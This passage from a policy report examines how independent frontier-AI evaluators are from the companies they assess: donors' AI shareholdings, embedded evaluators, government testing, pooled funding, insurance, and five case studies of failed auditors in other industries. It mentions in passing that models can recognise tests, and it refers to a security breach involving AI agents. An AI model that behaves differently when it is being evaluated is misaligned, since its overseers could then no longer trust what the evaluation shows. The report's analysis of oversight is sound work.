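The Forum's open letter goes further than AEF-1 on this point, because its first condition rules out evaluators that *any* frontier AI company owns or governs, though it might still allow a minority investment. American heart specialists have a clearer rule for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

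#### Donors with shares in AI

Some donors who support evaluators have also invested in AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that the charitable funder Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. Stan also reports that future giving depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. If a donor holds $1 billion of a company's shares and a harsh report cuts the share price by 1%, the donor loses $10 million.

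Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the problem is structural, whatever any individual intends, and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that evaluated oil companies. The test in METR's own policy is similar: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Government auditors call this independence in appearance.

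The oil comparison is fair about appearances, but it is less clear how these donors would influence evaluators. Many of them support this work because they think AI could be catastrophic, which might make an evaluator too ready to find danger. Evaluators could address both concerns by publishing their main donors' AI holdings, which would be much easier than finding donors without any.

#### The next invitation

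Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, make the same point.

The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, and mentions lawsuits and loss of funding. But a company unhappy with a report could instead invite a different evaluator next time and say it wanted a fresh perspective, which the letter's second condition encourages. A fixed term of several years that the company couldn't end early because of a bad report would protect evaluators better.

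These examples show ties and incentives, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring reported gaps in it, which is some evidence against that. But one critical report can't show how many criticisms other evaluators have left out.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information. He says he was only answering an evaluator's questions as part of his job, while the company says the dismissal had nothing to do with safety.

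Outsiders couldn't tell from these statements which account was right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee who talks to an evaluator could break a reasonable rule. But the dismissal could affect later evaluations even if the company's account was accurate. If other employees concluded that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, they would say less, and the evaluator wouldn't know what they had left out.

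In its letter, the Forum asks for candid private conversations with staff, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose protected whistleblower channels at the higher assurance levels. More simply, the evaluation contract could state what employees may discuss, and the company could give every employee a copy before the evaluator arrives.

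### Seeing more and depending more

An evaluator inside the company can read internal messages about a rushed release and question the engineer who objected to it. She can also compare a model's test results with records of how staff use it every day, which helps if the model can recognise tests. But the company controls her access, and after six months of regular contact with its safety team, she may come to see the company's problems as the team does.

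Evaluators with more access do more damage when they withhold findings. Suppose a company has ten serious safety problems. An outsider with only public access finds two and reports both. An embedded evaluator with full access finds seven, so the public learns more from her as long as she reports at least three. But if she reports only two, the public is worse off than with the outsider, because readers will assume that someone with full access would have found any other serious problems.

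Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors show that people can work at a site every day without working for the company that runs it. But they work for a federal regulator, and the plant's owner can't refuse to have them back. An embedded evaluator who is at a company by invitation has the same access but lacks that legal position.

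Dividing the work between two teams could ease the tension. An embedded team could investigate inside the company, while a second team that had never worked there checked its evidence and wrote the public conclusions. The second team would have less reason to be lenient, though it could check only the evidence the first team had collected. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing several independently chosen teams, each with full access. That would be expensive, and with so few evaluators, the teams might consist of former colleagues.

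### Alternatives to auditors that companies hire

Government testing removes the fee and can give evaluators legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, is considerably larger than METR or Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could recruit enough experts or keep up with the technology. They would also rather not give one institution so much power over AI, so they favour private auditors under public supervision.

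Governments also have their own interests. On the day he announced the accord, Trump said that the United States was leading the race with China and that he would never stifle the technology. Officials could therefore be under pressure to approve American models quickly. They could also be too hard on a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which forced their removal from public access.

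Outsiders can't easily judge whether the US government's AI testing is fair, because the administration has reportedly kept its framework for voluntary testing secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that some companies don't know whether they could submit their models, and fear that customers will prefer rivals the government has approved. Publishing the criteria while keeping the test questions private would address most of these concerns.

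*Pooled funding* would have companies pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a levy of $2 million on each of the accord's six signatories would raise $12 million, enough for a basic AAL-2 audit of each with about half left for repeat checks. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. In January they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The companies now plan to hire their own auditors by the same date.

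The objection is that whoever runs the fund takes over the company's influence. Rubio-Licht reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and is based on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. If the companies also chose the body's directors, the others might not be quick to defend an evaluator who upset one company, since their own models would be tested next. Independent directors would help, but the companies would still control access to their models.

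Assigning auditors would stop companies from choosing a lenient one, and it was part of a package of reforms that led auditors in Gujarat to report pollution more honestly. Frontier AI has fewer auditors, and they specialise. SecureBio works on biological risks, Apollo on deception, and Transluce on what happens inside a model. An official might have only one or two candidates for a given subject, so the company could guess which one would be assigned. Assignment would work better for routine checks that many firms can do, such as confirming that customers use the model the auditor tested.

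AI Frontiers proposes replacing the hired auditor with compulsory insurance. Developers would have to buy liability cover, and insurers would inspect them before setting a price. An auditor who misses a fault may lose some reputation, but an insurer would have to pay the claim. Insurers could still hire METR or a similar body to do the inspection, but they would want an accurate report rather than a flattering one.

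Insurers know little about the AI systems they would be insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore also have to give insurers access to this information.

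Insurance also works poorly for the largest risks. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, an average loss of $1 billion a year. If the policy pays out at most $10 billion, the insurer's average loss is $10 million a year. It will therefore set premiums and carry out inspections as though the risk were a hundredth of its real size.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that frontier AI companies form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Rajiv Dattani co-founded a company that insures AI and, according to Bak-Coleman, sits on METR's board, so he knows and has an interest in both insurance and evaluation. The members of a mutual would understand the technology far better than an ordinary insurer does. Each would also have a reason to inspect the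 others closely, since it would help pay for their accidents. But they would all save money by agreeing on standards that none of them found hard to meet.

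## Case reports: evaluators that missed what they were there to find

Company-hired auditors and in-house evaluators are new to frontier AI, but other industries have used both for decades. Some of these arrangements failed so badly that courts, legislators or researchers worked out why. The five cases here concern breast implants, an airliner, a hospital, a hospital inspectorate and software that screens job applicants.

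People studied all five cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often evaluators fail. An evaluator that misses one dangerous product in 10,000 could be involved in as many well-documented disasters as one that misses one in ten, if it assessed enough products. The cases also can't show that a particular weakness, such as announcing inspections in advance, usually leads to failure, because nobody holds an inquiry when the weakness does no harm. But a good inquiry can trace how a fault got past the people looking for it, which statistical studies rarely do.

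### Breast implants certified by TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. To sell them in the European Union, it needed a certificate from a notified body, so it hired the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV's main job was to check PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to make every implant match the approved design. Its inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records.

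For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before each visit, which was easy because TÜV gave about ten days' notice. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

*Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, in Irish Legal News, describes the case of one of them, Elisabeth Schmitt. She received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came out. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, she asked for €40,000 and argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using an approved silicone.

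In an invented example of such a check, a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show only ten tonnes of the approved kind, most of its implants must contain something else. An auditor could work this out without cutting open any implants. The factory might forge its invoices, but the auditor could ask the gel's supplier how much it had sold to the factory.

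The German courts referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court considered that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them. The court also held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to act once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This was a weak safeguard against fraud, because the checks most likely to produce such evidence were optional.

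French and German courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had rejected similar claims. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. After several appeals in France, a Paris court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

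PIP chose and paid TÜV, so TÜV had a financial reason not to inspect too closely. But TÜV failed more directly because its inspectors saw only what PIP had prepared for them. State-paid inspectors who made the same appointments and read the same documents would probably have missed the fraud too. TÜV lacked technical independence, meaning its own samples and sources of information. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

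### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. The manufacturer pays these employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. This arrangement is close to the embedded form, which scores lowest on all three kinds of independence in the engineers' table.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff in March 2019, killing 157.

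Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could set it off repeatedly while the pilots tried to climb. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the agency.

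The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee counted the delegates' conflicts of interest among the main causes. A delegate who reports a problem to the FAA may delay her employer's most important product, and that employer decides whether to promote her.

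The delegates' loyalties explain only part of the failure. Good Morning America quotes the committee's finding that, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. Even a fully independent FAA engineer would have had little reason to study a system that Boeing had described as minor. Boeing's label influenced the scope of its own assessment, which an evaluator with managerial independence would have decided for itself.

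The FAA's own employees weren't always effective either. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the agency sometimes overruled its technical experts. So replacing every Boeing delegate with a government engineer would not have been enough if managers ignored the engineers' advice.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it isn't a bipartisan consensus, although its basic account of MCAS is well established. Stephen Dickson, who then headed the FAA, accepted that certification could improve but denied that the system was broken. He had a point, because the FAA had used delegation for decades, during which flying became very safe. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than a government office could, so ending delegation would have lost expertise. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the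 FAA to approve individual delegates and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work.

### Mid Staffordshire hospital

The third failure involved several public bodies that didn't work for the hospital. Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands received very poor care. The Healthcare Commission (2009), which then inspected English hospitals, eventually found deficiencies at "virtually every stage" of emergency care, including too few staff, inadequate nursing and a lack of equipment.

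By then, the trust that ran the hospital had applied to become a *foundation trust*, a status that gives a hospital more freedom from central government. It had passed outside assessments by the regional health authority, the Department of Health, and Monitor (the regulator of foundation trusts). According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the trust gained this status shortly before the Healthcare Commission began a special investigation.

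The application process focused largely on finance and governance, according to a summary of Robert Francis's public inquiry by HFMA, an association for health-service finance staff. The trust had cut staff to repair its finances, and Francis, a barrister, found no evidence that it or the health authority had considered the effect on patients. A financial assessor could reasonably have counted the cuts as progress, even though a nurse would have seen them as a warning.

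The assessors also didn't combine what they knew. Monitor had financial expertise and the Healthcare Commission had clinical expertise, but Monitor learned of the Commission's concerns about the trust only after approving the trust's application. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* adds that hospitals had to rate themselves in several areas, and that managers might be less likely to notice failings that would jeopardise an application.

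Assessors who all relied on the hospital's own account were likely to miss the same problems, as were the clinic's two physicians who read the same incomplete record.

Evidence that the trust didn't control finally exposed the problem. Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) attributes this partly to people taking the hospital's high death rates seriously, but mainly to persistent complaints from a determined group of patients and relatives. The trust had blamed its death rates on the way it recorded patients' illnesses, which can distort such statistics. The figures alone might therefore not have settled the matter, but the relatives had sat on the wards and seen what was happening.

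The Department of Health was not a neutral assessor, because it wanted hospitals to become foundation trusts. But even if the assessors had been more independent, Monitor would still not have learned what the Healthcare Commission knew or what the relatives had seen.

### The Care Quality Commission

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) replaced the Healthcare Commission in 2009. Hospitals can't choose who inspects them or avoid the CQC's fees, so it has much of the separation that TÜV and Boeing's delegates lacked. According to Carnall Farrar's *Review into the operational effectiveness of the CQC* (2024), the new strategy the CQC published in 2021 led to a major reorganisation, new computer systems and a single framework for assessing every kind of service. These changes were supposed to make assessments simpler and better informed.

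In May 2024 the government asked Penelope Dash, a doctor and health-service manager, to examine how well the CQC was working. For the *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (2024), she spoke to about 200 managers, carers and clinicians and more than 100 people within the CQC. Nearly all of them had considerable concerns. Dash concluded that the CQC had lost much of its credibility and become worse at identifying poor care because of its internal failings. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, called the CQC "not fit for purpose".

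National Health Executive's *Future of the Care Quality Commission determined* reports that some hospital ratings were more than ten years old and some inspectors had never been in a hospital. Such an inspector can be impartial and still not realise that a ward has too few nurses for its patients.

The number of inspections had also fallen, from almost 16,000 in 2019–20 to about 7,000 in 2023–24. If the earlier number was enough to visit every organisation once every three years, the later one would allow a visit about once every seven. With an 80% chance of catching a fault at each visit, the formula for how long a fault lasts gives an average that rises from about two and a quarter years to just over five. The CQC goes more often to places it considers risky, so the real effect would vary. On the same day, the CQC published a second review (CQC, 2024) by Mike Richards, its former chief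 inspector of hospitals, who noted that long gaps between inspections also harm organisations that have improved since a poor rating.

Some of the people Dash interviewed were inspected by the CQC and so had an interest in criticising it. But CQC staff had similar concerns, and Richards's findings were entirely in line with Dash's. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) also analysed ten years of inspection records to see whether objective data supported the concerns.

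Unlike the other cases, Dash's review examined an organisation's general ability to find poor care. It shows how an evaluator can stay separate from the organisations it assesses and still lose the ability to assess them, though it doesn't establish that a missed inspection harmed a particular patient. The CQC accepted the main recommendations of both reviews and promised to appoint at least three chief inspectors with expertise in different sectors.

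### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of the five cases to AI evaluation. Since July 2023, it has required employers that rely heavily on software to screen applicants to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish a summary. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, but the city's law sets no minimum, so employers can keep using software that scores below 0.8.

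For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers software only if its output outweighs other factors in a decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Two companies can therefore use the same product when only one may need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether a company is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

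Some employers seem to have bought audits but kept the results private. Several auditors said they had clients who did this, and one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, whereas a published audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though it doesn't prove that they were.

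Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them, so employers didn't hide every unfavourable result. The quality of the evidence was a bigger problem, because the race or sex of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits.

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

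A few audits had almost no connection with how the software treated people. The law allows made-up test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors made up both the applicants and the software's scores for them, using a random-number generator for the scores. Made-up cases are useful when the system being tested has to respond to them, as in the clinic's yearly test.

The law requires auditors to have no financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people involved in the audits. Some auditors had existing relationships with their clients or sold them other services, and some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. Vendors held much of the data and were often reluctant to share it. One auditor said somebody acting in bad faith could easily select records that "would give stellar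 results". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

New York City's consumer and worker protection department was supposed to enforce the city's AI hiring law, but it missed problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an investigation by New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's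 test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department.

Enforcement may improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decision-making.

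### Which failures separation would have prevented

The table gives a judgment on each case, since nobody can rerun them with a more independent evaluator.

| Case | Separation that was missing | What else was missing | Would separation alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | The manufacturer chose and paid TÜV | Surprise visits, product samples, business records | Probably not |
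| 737 MAX | Boeing employed the FAA's delegates | Full information about MCAS | Perhaps, if the delegates had then reported the simulator test |
| Mid Staffordshire | The Department of Health wanted applications to succeed | Evidence about care, and sharing between regulators | No |
| Care Quality Commission | Little, as far as hospitals were concerned | Expertise, working systems, enough inspections | No |
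| New York hiring audits | Employers chose and paid auditors, and vendors held the data | A clear scope, complete data, competent enforcement | No |

Delegation did the most damage at Boeing, where people who knew about a dangerous test result had a reason to keep quiet. Paying the delegates from another source and protecting their careers might have changed what they did. In New York, paying auditors from a city fund would have removed one of their reasons to please employers, but it would not have supplied the missing data or stopped an employer from deciding that the law didn't apply.

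The FAA and the CQC also faced a conflict between independence and competence. The FAA needed Boeing's engineers because they understood the aircraft, and the CQC needed inspectors who had worked in hospitals.

These judgments are uncertain because the failures had several causes, and an inquiry can't test what would have happened without one of them. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The invoice check that would have exposed PIP seems obvious now, but in 2005 it was one of dozens an auditor might have made, and most would have found nothing.

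In most of these cases, the decisive evidence came from people outside the assessment. Surgeons reported ruptured implants, relatives complained about the wards, and researchers and the state comptroller examined New York's audits. Evaluators can learn from such people by making problems easy to report and following up on the reports. But if no outsider can connect the harm to the evaluated system, as could happen with Utah's AI renewals, there will rarely be an inquiry.
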